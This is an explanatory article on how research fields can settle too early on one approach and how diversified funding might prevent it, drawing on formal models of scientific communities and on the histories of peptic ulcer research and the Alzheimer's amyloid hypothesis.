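# Premature convergence in research fields and diverse funding as a remedy

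## What it means for a research field to settle too early

A research funder can back the approach to a problem that looks best now, or it can spread its money over several. Without money for laboratories, students and data, researchers have little chance of learning how well an approach works. Theorists of science describe the funder's choice as a trade-off between exploitation (getting results from what already seems to work) and exploration (finding out whether something else works better).

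Whether a funder should split its budget between two approaches depends on how much each one's chance of success falls with less money, and on whether they tend to fail together. Suppose approach A has a 50 per cent chance of solving the problem with the whole budget, and approach B has a 30 per cent chance. If half the budget gives each approach four-fifths of its full-budget chance, splitting the money gives A a 40 per cent chance and B a 24 per cent chance. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one approach works is 1 − (0.60 × 0.76), or about 54 per cent, which is slightly better than funding A alone. If half the budget gives each approach only half its full-budget chance, the combined chance is about 36 per cent, and the funder should back A alone. Even when each approach keeps four-fifths of its chance, splitting is worse if B works only where A works too, because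 the combined chance is then 40 per cent.

The calculation leaves out what a funder can learn by splitting the money. After a few years, the funder can look at the results and move the remaining money to the leading approach. This option is most valuable when the current ranking of approaches is uncertain, and worth little when the ranking is well founded or when patients are waiting for the treatment.

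*Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (2016) concludes that each additional sum given to the same researchers yields less additional output. The paper sets out arguments for both increasing and decreasing returns. If the best researchers also use resources most efficiently, giving them more should raise output more than proportionally. But large projects need more coordination, and large budgets take more hours of proposal writing. The finding concerns researchers and applies only partly to whole approaches, because some approaches, such as those that need a particle accelerator, produce nothing below a certain size.

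There is also an older dispute about whether it is worse to fund bad projects or to reject brilliant ones. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, argued in 1962 that reviewers should keep out implausible work even if they occasionally reject a brilliant project. The philosopher Donald Gillies would rather fund some projects that fail than lose the brilliant ones. Avin recounts the dispute in *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* and notes, as Polanyi did, that the more original a project is, the harder it is to judge whether it is plausible. Reviewers are therefore least reliable on the proposals that Polanyi and Gillies disagree about.

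### Early agreement and fair agreement

Premature convergence happens when a field settles on one approach before anyone has tested the alternatives enough to tell which is best. Stanford's *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science* (2015) uses the near-synonym "premature consensus".

Duede and Evans (2024) argue in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* that a field needs agreement, because scientists can't judge one another's work unless they share problems, methods and standards of proof. But if ten laboratories use the same data, the same technique and each other's former students, their ten confirmations of a result are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones. Their mistakes are correlated errors, which several people make together because they share assumptions, training or information.

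A research field settles too early when it agrees on one approach before the rivals have had enough money and time to produce results that could have counted in their favour. In ordinary agreement, the rivals had that chance and the results went against them. This distinction doesn't depend on whether the chosen approach later turns out to be right, since a field can choose correctly by luck or choose wrongly after testing its options properly.

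Lock-in is the persistence of a dominant approach, even as contrary evidence grows, because careers, tools and reviewers depend on it. Premature convergence may lead to lock-in, but a field that settles early and can easily change course loses only some time. The amyloid hypothesis holds that build-up of the protein fragment amyloid-beta in the brain starts the process that causes Alzheimer's disease. Much of the argument over this hypothesis is about whether the field both converged too early and became locked in.

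The usual remedy is transient diversity, which means keeping rival approaches alive long enough to test them, but not so long that the field never agrees. Eventual agreement matters as much as the early diversity. Duede and Evans give the American defence research agency DARPA as a partial model, because it gathers diverse approaches to a problem and then ruthlessly cuts all but the winners. Transient diversity protects minority approaches, which some informed researchers think viable but which get a small share of a field's money and people. A small share alone does not qualify an idea, since perpetual motion also has one.

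### How money can narrow a field

An approach that succeeds early attracts grants, which pay for training students and building tools. The researchers trained this way then review the next round of applications. Rival approaches have had little money, so they lack the data that would make them look competitive, and the early favorite is funded again.

Sociologists have studied the first stage of premature convergence as the Matthew effect, Robert Merton's 1968 term for the tendency of recognition and resources to go to those who already have them. *Tracing scientific influence* (2010) describes it as positive feedback, in which something's growth rate depends on its present size, and applies the idea to scientific fields and technologies as well as people. Whether a leader's share grows depends on how strongly funders favour size. For example, two approaches might hold 55 and 45 per cent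 of a budget. If funders divide each new budget in proportion to present size, the shares stay the same. If they divide it in proportion to the square of present size, the leader's share rises from 55 per cent to 60, 69, 83 and 96 in four rounds, though nobody has learned anything about which approach is better.

Real funding systems show this kind of feedback among researchers. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared young Dutch researchers who had narrowly won an early-career grant with others who had narrowly missed one despite nearly identical scores. The winners had a 26 per cent chance of getting a mid-career grant, against 10 per cent for the losers, and received more than twice as much further funding over eight years, though their publications and citations were no better. Part of the gap arose because fewer of the losers applied for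 the mid-career grant (40 per cent, against 59 per cent of the winners).

Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect when they repeated the comparison across fourteen programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. Later funding went to 20 per cent of narrow winners and 18 per cent of narrow losers. They also trace the difference mainly to who applies again, and found no sign that reviewers favour past winners. The Matthew effect among individual researchers is therefore probably real but fairly modest. How it affects research approaches has to be inferred. One discouraged applicant's withdrawal makes little difference to an approach that a hundred others are pursuing, but it removes a fifth of the work on an approach pursued by only five laboratories.

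Training also draws scientists toward established ideas. Stanford describes how junior scientists in a modern laboratory spend years working on its head's research programme while learning to write the kind of proposal that panels approve. A head who pursues an unorthodox idea therefore puts the junior scientists' careers at risk too. This training period has grown longer. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, the median age at which researchers with a PhD won their first grant as project leader rose from 36 in 1980 to 42 in 2002.

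Fields can also settle too early on tools. According to Duede and Evans, the datasets and software that perform best early on can become a field's standard, after which a funder trying to save money sees the alternatives as redundant and stops paying for them. Duede and Evans add that a method's early results make it look better than it is, because its inventors try it first on the problems that suit it best.

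When the beneficiaries become reviewers, they may favour related work, but they may also judge it more accurately. *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013) linked almost 100,000 NIH applications to the committees that judged them, and counted reviewers as related to an applicant if they had recently cited the applicant's work. Each additional related reviewer among a committee's more influential members raised the chance of funding by 3.1 per cent, about as much as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in the application's quality. But related reviewers also distinguished good applications from bad ones more accurately. Li estimated that ignoring these relationships would have lowered the quality of NIH-funded research by two to three per cent. In the published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Li says more cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate"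 the harm from bias. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016) found that reviewers who rated their own expertise higher tended to score more harshly, which simple favouritism would not easily explain.

These results are evidence against the idea that panels are mere cartels. They are weaker evidence on whether panels undervalue minority approaches, because Li measured quality by later publications and citations, and work in a crowded approach has more people to cite it. Resch and colleagues tested this more directly in an experiment that Stanford reports. They sent reviewers fictitious medical studies with equally strong evidence, and the reviewers gave higher ratings to those that supported conventional treatments than to those that supported unorthodox ones.

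Even a perfectly fair reviewer can help keep funding on approaches that already have it. Li writes that committees for large NIH grants expect such strong preliminary results that researchers often submit work they have nearly finished. Applicants therefore need funding to produce the results that win them more. Very novel proposals are also at a disadvantage. Avin cites a study by Boudreau and colleagues in which proposals scored best when about half their key terms were new to the literature, and scores fell steeply once more than 70 per cent were. A panel can defensibly choose a well-supported proposal over one with little evidence, but the second may lack evidence because earlier panels made the same choice.

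### One dominant funder, or many that copy one another

None of these steps requires a dominant funder. Students learn their supervisor's methods whoever pays the stipend, and researchers adopt a standard dataset whoever funds them. Grants can also follow early success when there are many funders, if those funders read the same journals and consult the same experts. Scientists may even narrow a field without any steering from funders. Kummerfeld and Zollman found in computer simulations that researchers left to themselves explore too little, and *The natural selection of conservative science*, a paper by the philosopher Cailin O'Connor, considers whether a selection process within science could produce the drift towards safe work.

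A dominant funder also deprives applicants of a second opinion. Li notes that most NIH applicants have only one or two committees that suit their science. If the NIH is also the only large source of money for their subject, a few dozen people can shut out an approach even if no one copies their decisions. With ten funders of equal size, all ten would have to refuse it, which will happen only if they make correlated errors.

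Funders' independence therefore matters more than their number, and Stanford's history of scientific patronage supports this. The aristocrats who paid for early modern science sometimes restricted what their clients could study, but their whims differed and few knew enough to dictate theory or method, so their restrictions did not push a whole field in one direction. Panels of professional peers tend to agree with one another because they know far more than those patrons did.

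A dominant funder can also widen a field, since it can decide on its own to set money aside for unpopular work. This is one reason to distinguish agenda concentration from funder concentration. Agenda concentration is how much of a field's work falls within its largest research agendas, where a research agenda is a line of work with a shared method and a shared account of how it would solve the problem. Funder concentration is how much of a field's money comes from its largest funders, and it can be high when agenda concentration is low, or the reverse.

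Both can be measured with an effective number:

effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Each s is one agenda's or funder's share of the total, written as a fraction. The result is the number of equal-sized agendas or funders that would give the same concentration. Three agendas with shares of 70, 20 and 10 per cent give 1 / (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01), or about 1.9, so the field is slightly more concentrated than one with two equal agendas. Economists call the denominator the Herfindahl–Hirschman index and use it to judge how competitive a market is.

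| Shares (per cent) | Sum of squares | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 70, 20, 10 | 0.540 | 1.9 |
| 70, 20, and ten agendas of 1 each | 0.531 | 1.9 |
| 35, 35, 20, 10 | 0.295 | 3.4 |

Replacing the smallest agenda with ten tiny ones hardly changes the figure, which is an advantage if the question is where the money goes. The last row shows a weakness, because it describes the same field as the first row but counts the largest agenda as two. Any claim about agenda concentration therefore depends on how the analyst divides the field into agendas. Funders are easier to count, though it may be right to count two foundations as one if they take advice from the same person.

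A field funded by a single agency that divides its budget equally among five agendas has an effective number of funders of 1 and an effective number of agendas of 5. If ten equal foundations all support the same agenda, those numbers are 10 and 1, and the field is less diversified despite having more funders.

### What a case has to show

A high concentration figure is compatible with a field that tested its options and chose well. Before a case counts as premature convergence caused by funding, it has to show three things:

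1. The money was concentrated: most of it went to one approach, or to very few.
2. Viable rivals were starved of it. Informed researchers wanted to pursue them, and what stopped those researchers was a shortage of money and not a run of bad results.
3. The field would have done better with a wider spread.

Grant records can usually settle the first point. The second is harder, because applications that were never written leave no record, and rejected applicants tend to believe their ideas were viable. The third is about what would have happened under different funding. The failure of the dominant approach doesn't establish it, since the rivals might have failed too. A rival that succeeded once it was funded is better evidence, especially if the technology it needed had existed for years. Cases where concentration succeeded also belong in the comparison, because failures alone can't show whether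 concentration caused them or merely preceded them.

People now ask these questions about alignment research, a young field of technical work meant to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Companies that build the systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, do much of this work. Non-profits such as Redwood Research, university groups and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute do the rest. One of the field's better-known agendas is mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour by finding the computations inside it. Researchers can estimate, at least roughly, how the field's money and staff are divided among agendas. The third condition cannot yet be checked, because nobody knows which agendas will work on systems far more capable than today's, and funders have to choose among them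 before finding out.

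## Peptic ulcers and the formal models built on them

A peptic ulcer is an open sore in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. For most of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach acid and treated patients with antacids and surgery. Today they mainly blame a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, and prescribe antibiotics. Philosophers of science often use this history as an example of a field that settled on the wrong explanation even though each scientist behaved sensibly. The philosopher Kevin Zollman had ulcers in mind when he introduced the idea of transient diversity in 2010 and a mathematical model of how a field can go wrong in this way.

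### What happened to the bacterial explanation

In Zollman's history, both explanations date from about 1875. Several researchers saw spiral bacteria in the stomachs of humans and other mammals before 1900. Doctors found in 1915 that antacids relieved the symptoms, and in 1951 a doctor reported treating ulcers with an antibiotic. In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, examined stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 people. He found no bacteria living there and concluded that earlier observers had seen contamination. But the stain he used shows *H. pylori* much less clearly than a silver stain, which laboratories used mainly on nerve tissue.

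On this account, researchers trusted Palmer's large negative study over the small positive ones, and nearly all of them worked on stomach acid for about three decades. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, began giving ulcer patients antibiotics in 1958, reportedly with great success. He couldn't get his results published, and the authorities eventually fined him.

By 1978 gastroenterologists were reporting that controlling acid didn't cure ulcers, because symptoms came back when treatment stopped. In 1979 Robin Warren, working in Perth, saw the bacteria in a human stomach. He and Barry Marshall published their findings in the early 1980s and met with disbelief. In frustration, Marshall drank a solution containing the bacteria, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. Other researchers replicated the work, and the two men won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

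This history probably blames Palmer too much for ending interest in the bacterial explanation, since hardly anyone was pursuing it by the time of his study. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the English-language literature on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953, the decade before his study. Of the 162 papers they analysed, 145 mentioned acid. Only four named bacteria as a possible cause, and three of those just listed them among many others.

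Radomski and colleagues offer several reasons for the earlier decline of the bacterial hypothesis. Edward Rosenow, one of its well-known proponents, had blamed streptococci that spread from infected teeth and tonsils, but other researchers couldn't reproduce his results. From 1943 surgeons could cut the vagus nerve to reduce acid secretion, and this treatment seemed to work. Doctors in the Second World War saw ulcers multiply among soldiers and began to focus on stress. Many researchers had also stopped looking for a single cause, so the field never faced the simple choice between acid and bacteria that the usual story describes.

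The search covers only English-language papers that a medical database had tagged as being about the causes of ulcers, and citation records from the period are too thin to show how many researchers relied on Palmer. It also doesn't show when the decline began. Still, the results make it unlikely that the field changed direction because one misleading study spread too widely. Radomski and colleagues doubt that historians will easily find a case where this did happen, partly because a widely read mistake has more readers who might catch it. Palmer himself cited a 1940 paper that had warned about his staining method.

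Neither version of the history gives concentrated funding much of a role. In Zollman's version, shared information narrowed the field. In the revised version, the field narrowed mostly because of failed replications, a successful operation and changing medical fashions. Marshall suspected that drug companies' financial interests slowed the acceptance of his discovery, but by then the field had been narrow for decades. Radomski and colleagues suggest checking the period's grant applications to see whether anyone proposed bacterial work and was turned down. Until someone does, the ulcer case is good evidence that a field can converge prematurely, but poor evidence that funders cause it. The case meets the hardest of the three conditions because the neglected rival eventually succeeded, using a stain that had been available all along.

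### How a group of sensible scientists can settle on the wrong answer

Zollman's model doesn't depend on the details of the ulcer story. In its simplest form, a group of doctors can treat a disease with an old drug, whose success rate they know, or a new drug, whose rate they don't. Each doctor prescribes whichever drug currently looks better, counts the successes, and hears the results of the colleagues they are linked to. The doctors then update their beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits, because a gambler can learn how often a machine pays out only by playing it.

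Nobody in the model prescribes a drug that looks worse just to learn about it. Zollman defends this assumption by arguing that scientists earn jobs and grants through current successes, so each would rather let others test the options that look worse. The assumption matters because the new drug produces evidence only while somebody is prescribing it. If a run of bad luck makes it look worse than the old drug, everyone who has seen those results stops prescribing it, and no further evidence arrives to correct them.

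In the 2010 version, two numbers, α and β, describe each scientist's opinion of a treatment. They work like remembered successes and failures from earlier patients. After n new patients and s successes, the scientist's estimate of the success rate is:

estimate = (α + s) / (α + β + n)

Suppose the old drug works 50 per cent of the time and the new one 55 per cent, and a research group starts with no opinion about the new drug (α and β both equal 1, which treats every success rate as equally likely). The group tries the new drug on ten patients. If four recover, its estimate is 5/12, or about 42 per cent, so it goes back to the old drug. A group acting alone has about a 26 per cent chance of seeing four or fewer recoveries and abandoning the better drug after its first trial.

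If three groups run this trial separately, the chance that all three stop at this point is 0.26 × 0.26 × 0.26, or about 1.8 per cent. If they pool their results before deciding, they have 30 patients instead of ten, which makes their estimate more accurate, but they also make one decision instead of three. They will all stop if 14 or fewer patients recover, and the chance of that is about 23 per cent. Keeping the groups apart for one round therefore raises the chance that someone is still testing the better drug in the second round from about 77 per cent to about 98 per cent. The groups must share their results eventually, or those that stopped will never find out that they were wrong.

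Zollman simulated this process on networks of different shapes. In a complete network, every scientist sees everyone's results. In a cycle, the scientists form a ring and each sees only the results of two neighbours. A wheel adds a central scientist connected to everyone. The treatments' success rates differed by only a tenth of a percentage point, and each scientist tried their preferred treatment 1,000 times per round for up to 10,000 rounds. The cycle found the better treatment most reliably, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. With ten scientists in the simpler version of the model, the complete network succeeds about 89 per cent of the time and the cycle about 97 per cent. Scientists in a cycle take longer to agree, and in the meantime some of them keep testing the better treatment.

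Stubbornness can have the same effect. Zollman's scientists at first drew α and β from between zero and four, so their initial opinions carried the weight of at most eight patients, and a single round of 1,000 could easily overturn them. When he raised the maximum into the thousands, the complete network became the most reliable of the three, because its members no longer abandoned a treatment after a few bad results but still saw enough evidence to change their minds eventually. The cycle did worse than before because its members were now both stubborn and poorly informed, and many of these communities still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. Either limited communication or stubbornness can preserve diversity for long enough, but combining them makes it last too long.

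### How narrow the benefit of less communication is

The conclusion that scientists might do better by hearing less from each other holds only under rather special conditions. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) reran the simulations with a wider range of settings. In a group of ten scientists, the cycle's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better treatment worked 51 per cent of the time instead of 50.1, and it disappeared at 52.5 per cent. Larger communities also needed less protection from bad luck. With 100 scientists and the better treatment again working 50.1 per cent of the time, the complete network was right 99.12 per cent of the time and the cycle 100 per cent. The complete network took an average of 20 rounds to agree, compared with 1,977 for the cycle.

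In the drug example, if the new drug works 70 per cent of the time, bad luck rarely hides its advantage, so keeping the three research groups separate would prevent few errors.

| True success rate of new drug | One group of ten patients stops | Three separate groups all stop | Three groups pooling 30 patients stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 26% | 1.8% | 23% |
| 70% | 4.7% | 0.01% | 0.6% |

Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that sparse communication helps only when a problem is hard, meaning that the options are close in quality, the researchers are few, or each batch of data is small. They point out that the resulting advice is odd, since scientists would share less data exactly when data are scarce. They also doubt that anyone can tell which real fields resemble the hard cases. The models are so simplified that their settings don't correspond to anything measurable in a field such as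 gastroenterology.

In all the models they discuss, a community does need a period of diversity to learn reliably. They object to creating that diversity by withholding information. Having scientists keep testing both options, or requiring them to collect a certain amount of data before dropping one, would protect the field while letting everyone see all the evidence. Kummerfeld and Zollman's simulations, in which scientists sometimes try the option they consider worse, support this. The cycle outperforms the complete network when scientists seldom do so, but the complete network does better when they do it often. Rosenstock and colleagues found that both differences shrink as the problem gets easier.

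In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a review of the field, Zollman (2025) now similarly writes that the value of diverse behaviour depends critically on how difficult the problem is, and that whether it justifies a slower consensus depends on the case. The review also reports some experimental support for the benefit. Several research teams gave search problems to volunteers in artificial networks, and limiting what the volunteers could see sometimes improved the group's performance by making their choices more varied. These short laboratory tasks show that the mechanism can work in people, but not that it matters in a research field that lasts for decades.

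More recent modelling suggests another limit of the models above, in which scientists with the same evidence agree about which approach is better. Michelini and Osorio (2025), in *Can Scientific Communities Benefit from a Diversity of Standards?*, simulated scientists who judge the same approach by different but legitimate standards, as climate modellers do when some want global averages and others want regional forecasts. These communities did best when members constantly reported everything they had tried, including the approaches they had rejected, because an approach that failed by one scientist's standards could meet another's. Differences in standards already keep members from all rushing to the same approach, so sharing is less likely to cause premature convergence.

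### Dividing the work without hiding information

Two decades before Zollman's paper, Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked how a field might keep pursuing rival approaches even when everyone has the same information and agrees about which is best. He imagined chemists in 1787 who all switch theories at noon because one experiment has moved the odds from 51–49 to 49–51. Each of them has followed the evidence, yet the community has put all its effort into a theory that is barely ahead. Anyone directing the whole field would have kept some chemists on each theory.

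Kitcher worked this out with chemists who want to know the structure of a molecule and can choose between two methods. He assumed that at most one of the methods will work, and that extra staff help a great deal at first and less and less later on. If n people use a method, its chance of success is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the most that unlimited staff could achieve and k measures how quickly the method responds to effort. With N chemists in total, the best number to put on the first method is:

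n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

In an example with 100 chemists, one method has at most a 50 per cent chance of success and a second has at most 30 per cent. With k = 0.1, ten people give either method about 63 per cent of its maximum chance. The formula puts 53 chemists on the first method and 47 on the second, for a combined chance of success of about 79 per cent. If everyone chooses the better method, the chance is only 50 per cent. The last few dozen people on a crowded method add almost nothing, so the field loses very little by moving them.

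Kitcher's more surprising result is that selfish chemists may divide themselves up almost this well. Suppose whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of getting it. A chemist on a crowded method has many rivals and may have better odds on the less promising one. In the example, chemists stop switching when about 63 are on the first method and 37 on the second, which again gives the field about a 79 per cent chance of success. They reach this division without a director assigning them or anyone hiding results.

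This works less well when an approach needs a critical mass. If a method achieves almost nothing until, say, 20 people are working on it, a chemist who switches alone gains nothing, and everyone may stay on the first method. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory head who can move a whole group to the new method. A funder who pays for several laboratories at once could do the same. A small grant may be nearly useless to a minority approach like this, since it pays for a lone researcher who can't make the method work. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, also argues that a good division of work depends on institutions inside and outside science as well as on an invisible hand.

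Kitcher also assumes that his chemists know each method's real prospects. In the example, nobody will leave the first method unless the second one's maximum chance of success appears to be above about 5 per cent. If the whole field wrongly puts it at 1 per cent, chemists seeking the prize will all stay with the first method, however good the second really is. Competition for credit can therefore reduce overcrowding, but not when everyone underestimates the alternative. Ulcer researchers in the 1950s were probably in this position.

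### When a worse approach leads to a better one

In Zollman's and Kitcher's models, the options are fixed and the only question is which is best. But research approaches also change as people work on them, and one that is actually worse today may lead to something better. The philosopher Jingyi Wu studied this with the NK landscape, a model from theoretical biology. An approach in this model consists of N yes-or-no choices, such as whether to use a particular instrument or ask a particular question. Wu used 20 choices, which gives about a million possible approaches. The value of each choice depends on K of the others, so a change that improves one approach may make another worse.

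Modellers picture the result as a landscape in which height stands for quality. When K is zero, there is a single hill, and anyone who keeps making small improvements will reach the top. When K is higher, the landscape is rugged, with many peaks of different heights, and a scientist who has climbed a low one can't improve further by small steps.

Wu compared two communities of 100 scientists with the same starting approaches and the same network. Members of both tried small changes on their own and periodically copied their neighbours. In the first community, they copied the best approach they could see. In the second, they picked at random from all the approaches better than their own. The first community was ahead early on and agreed sooner, but the second usually ended up with better approaches. Copying the best had drawn everyone to the same part of the landscape before anyone had explored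 the rest. The second community also stayed accurate when its members were highly connected, so it could communicate freely without losing its diversity. Its advantage was less reliable when scientists copied one another in every round, which left too little time to develop each approach.

When Wu mixed the two kinds of scientist, those who copied the best did better at first and later benefited from what the others found. Exploration is a public good in these models because one person bears the burden and everyone gains, so scientists left to themselves explore too little.

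### Why funding looks like the better tool

Later models show that transient diversity can also come from confirmation bias, distrust between groups, or companies keeping their results secret. In one of Wu's models, even unjustly ignoring marginalised colleagues prolongs exploration, though this mainly benefits the people being ignored, who still learn from everyone. Wu and O'Connor reviewed these mechanisms and asked which ones a scientific community should use. They mainly recommend that funding bodies coordinate research so that most of the money supports the most promising approaches and a smaller part reliably goes to the others.

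The recommendation comes from decision theory, which has studied how a single gambler should play several slot machines. In some simple strategies that work well, the gambler mostly plays the machine that looks best, tries the others a small fraction of the time, and may reduce that fraction as evidence builds up. A scientific community could copy this by having a few laboratories work on the less promising options and report their results to everyone. No one has to be ignorant or biased for this to work, and the funder can adjust the amount of exploration to suit the problem.

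Limiting communication offers much less control. Rosenstock and colleagues showed that it slows learning enormously and brings little benefit unless the problem is hard. Journals and conference organisers can rarely tell in advance how hard a problem is. Limiting communication may also split a field into camps that never agree, and it conflicts with the norm that academic scientists share their results, which Wu and O'Connor think is worth protecting for other reasons. They accept temporary isolation as a check on errors, though. For example, the Event Horizon Telescope project had four teams produce images of a black hole separately before comparing them, which made the teams less likely to copy one another's mistakes.

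Wu and O'Connor object to encouraging stubbornness for a different reason. In the models, a moderate amount helps and a large amount produces lasting disagreement, but nobody knows how to make scientists stubborn to just the right degree. Scientists who hold out against a well-founded consensus can also damage public trust. A stubborn minority may still be useful where it already exists. Kitcher makes this point about the few geologists who kept defending continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when the physics seemed to rule it out. A funder can keep such people employed without asking anyone else to reason badly.

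Coordinated funding has practical problems. A brain-imaging laboratory can't switch topics as easily as someone who builds computer models, so Wu and O'Connor suggest long-term grants for laboratories that already work on unpopular approaches. Researchers in these laboratories may deserve some compensation, because they risk missing out on discoveries and credit for everyone else's sake. If a field has many funders, they need to consult each other so that some branch out when others concentrate on one approach. Companies, which pay for 72 per cent of research and development in the United States, may not cooperate at all. Wu and O'Connor therefore favour rules that require companies to share their findings, perhaps after a delay.

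More diversity is sometimes the wrong goal. In medicine, doctors shouldn't enrol patients in a trial of a treatment they believe is worse, so funders can ethically support trials of rival treatments only while experts genuinely disagree. Industries have also paid for research to prolong doubt, as tobacco companies did by funding work on asbestos as a cause of lung disease. In such cases, a funder that protected every dissenting view would help delay a correct conclusion.

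The weakest part of the proposal is that someone has to decide which of the unpromising approaches deserve the smaller share of funding. A funding body advised by the field will tend to share the field's mistakes. Wu and O'Connor suggest lotteries for cases where experts disagree, perhaps weighted so that favoured approaches win more often but others still have a chance. A lottery takes some of the choice away from reviewers, but it can only draw from submitted proposals. Only one of the 162 ulcer papers from 1943 to 1953 took the bacterial explanation seriously, so a lottery held in 1953 might have had no bacterial proposal to draw.

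## Alzheimer's disease: how the amyloid hypothesis came to dominate

Since the 1980s, researchers have wanted to study the role of viruses, inflammation and faulty waste disposal inside nerve cells in Alzheimer's, so a grant lottery would have had plenty of unorthodox proposals to draw from. Many of these researchers say that reviewers turned them down for not studying amyloid. Their complaints have made Alzheimer's the best-known modern example of alleged premature convergence. It is hard to judge whether the field converged too early, because the amyloid hypothesis had strong evidence behind it when the field adopted it.

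### Why amyloid looked like the cause

In 1906 the German psychiatrist Alois Alzheimer described the brain of a woman who had developed dementia in middle age. He saw clumps of protein (plaques) between the nerve cells and twisted threads (tangles) inside the cells. For the next 70 years doctors diagnosed Alzheimer's disease only in people under 65, according to a history by APM Reports (2019), the investigative unit of American Public Media. Nobody could tell from a dead brain whether the plaques had caused the damage or were left over from it.

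Genetics seemed to answer that question. In 1984 George Glenner and Caine Wong found that the plaques in Alzheimer's disease and those in Down syndrome consist of the same protein fragment, amyloid-beta. Doctors already knew that virtually everyone with Down syndrome developed Alzheimer's if they lived to 50, recalls the neuroscientist Rachael Neve (2022), writing for the Good Science Project, a group that campaigns to reform research funding. In 1987 Neve's laboratory and three others isolated the gene for the amyloid precursor protein (APP), the large protein from which enzymes cut amyloid-beta. The gene is on chromosome 21, and people with Down syndrome have an extra copy of that chromosome.

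The most persuasive evidence came from a family in Nottingham. Carol Jennings, a schoolteacher, wrote to John Hardy's laboratory in London to say that her father and several of her aunts and uncles had developed Alzheimer's in their mid-fifties. In November 1990 the laboratory found that affected relatives shared a mutation in the APP gene, which made them produce too much amyloid. Other researchers then found mutations in two more genes, presenilin 1 and presenilin 2, whose proteins help cut up the APP protein. These are still the only three genes known to cause Alzheimer's directly rather than raise the risk of it, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Causes Alzheimer's?*. Because people carry an inherited mutation from conception, it can't be a result of the disease, as plaques might be.

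In 1992 Hardy and his colleague Gerald Higgins published a short article in *Science* that named the "amyloid cascade hypothesis". In the standard version of the hypothesis, amyloid-beta builds up first, a second protein called tau then forms tangles, nerve cells die, and dementia follows. Hardy and Higgins reasoned that if amyloid causes the disease in families like the Jenningses, it may do so in everyone. The article now has more than 10,000 citations.

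The argument was weakest where it generalized from some patients to all of them. Only about 600 families worldwide have the Jenningses' form of the disease, and most patients fall ill after 65 without any such mutation. The Alzheimer's researcher Hussein Yassine (2026), in *Have We Misunderstood Amyloid?*, thinks companies had good reasons to pursue amyloid but asks whether they moved too quickly from the inherited disease to the common one.

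The mutations also change more than the amount of amyloid-beta. In 1989 Neve and Bruce Yankner reported that a longer piece of APP, which contains amyloid-beta, killed nerve cells in a dish, while amyloid-beta alone did not. More recently, the neuroscientist Ralph Nixon's group found that too much of this longer piece disrupts the compartments in which cells digest their waste. The mutations could therefore cause the disease through the longer piece rather than through amyloid-beta.

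In *Fallacies in Neuroscience*, Karl Herrup (2022) objects to what others made of Hardy and Higgins's idea, but he does not fault the two for proposing it as a hypothesis. People with Alzheimer's have plaques, and amyloid-beta can poison nerve cells, but neither fact proves that plaques cause the disease. The genetic evidence is stronger, and in 1992 the alternatives (viruses, aluminium, environmental toxins, "accelerated aging") were mostly vague, so it would have been reasonable for a funder to put most of the available money into amyloid research at that point.

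### From a hypothesis to a default

The political demand for a single, curable disease came before the amyloid hypothesis. When Robert Butler became founding director of the US National Institute on Aging (NIA) in 1976, most doctors regarded senility as part of growing old. A few researchers had begun to argue that much of it was Alzheimer's disease, because they often found plaques and tangles in the brains of old people with dementia. Butler took up the idea. He believed the public would pay for research on a specific disease but not on the biology of ageing, and he told Congress that Alzheimer's was "the polio of geriatrics". He also helped create what became the Alzheimer's Association, to lobby for research money.

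The new definition made discoveries about a few middle-aged patients seem relevant to millions of older ones. It also encouraged researchers to look for one cause. Zaven Khachaturian, who directed the NIA's Alzheimer's research, told APM Reports he was pleased to be able to tell Congress that his scientists had found the gene and the molecule, and that removing the molecule would solve the disease.

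Drug companies liked the hypothesis for a similar reason, since it gave them a molecule to remove. In the mid-1990s, Karen Ashe engineered a mouse that produces human amyloid-beta, develops plaques and shows symptoms resembling dementia. It became one of the field's favourite ways to study the disease. But because amyloid causes the mouse's illness, the mouse is much better for testing drugs that remove amyloid than drugs that work in other ways.

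By the end of the 1990s, according to Quanta Magazine, amyloid was the clear favourite of both public funders and companies, and about two-thirds of the clinical trials between 2002 and 2012 targeted it. Daniel Alkon, who ran a neuroscience laboratory at the NIH for decades before leading a drug company, offers an explanation for the companies' choice in an article by Joanne Silberner for The Free Press. An executive whose amyloid drug failed could say that the leading academics had recommended the approach, but one whose unorthodox drug failed had no such excuse. Competition between companies spending their own money did little to diversify the research if they all took the same advice.

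The consensus affected students too. In 2015 Kyle Travaglini, a new graduate student at Stanford whose grandmother had Alzheimer's, asked two professors about working on the disease. They advised him not to choose it even for a class project, saying that anti-amyloid drugs would work within two or three years, and he wrote his thesis on the lung instead.

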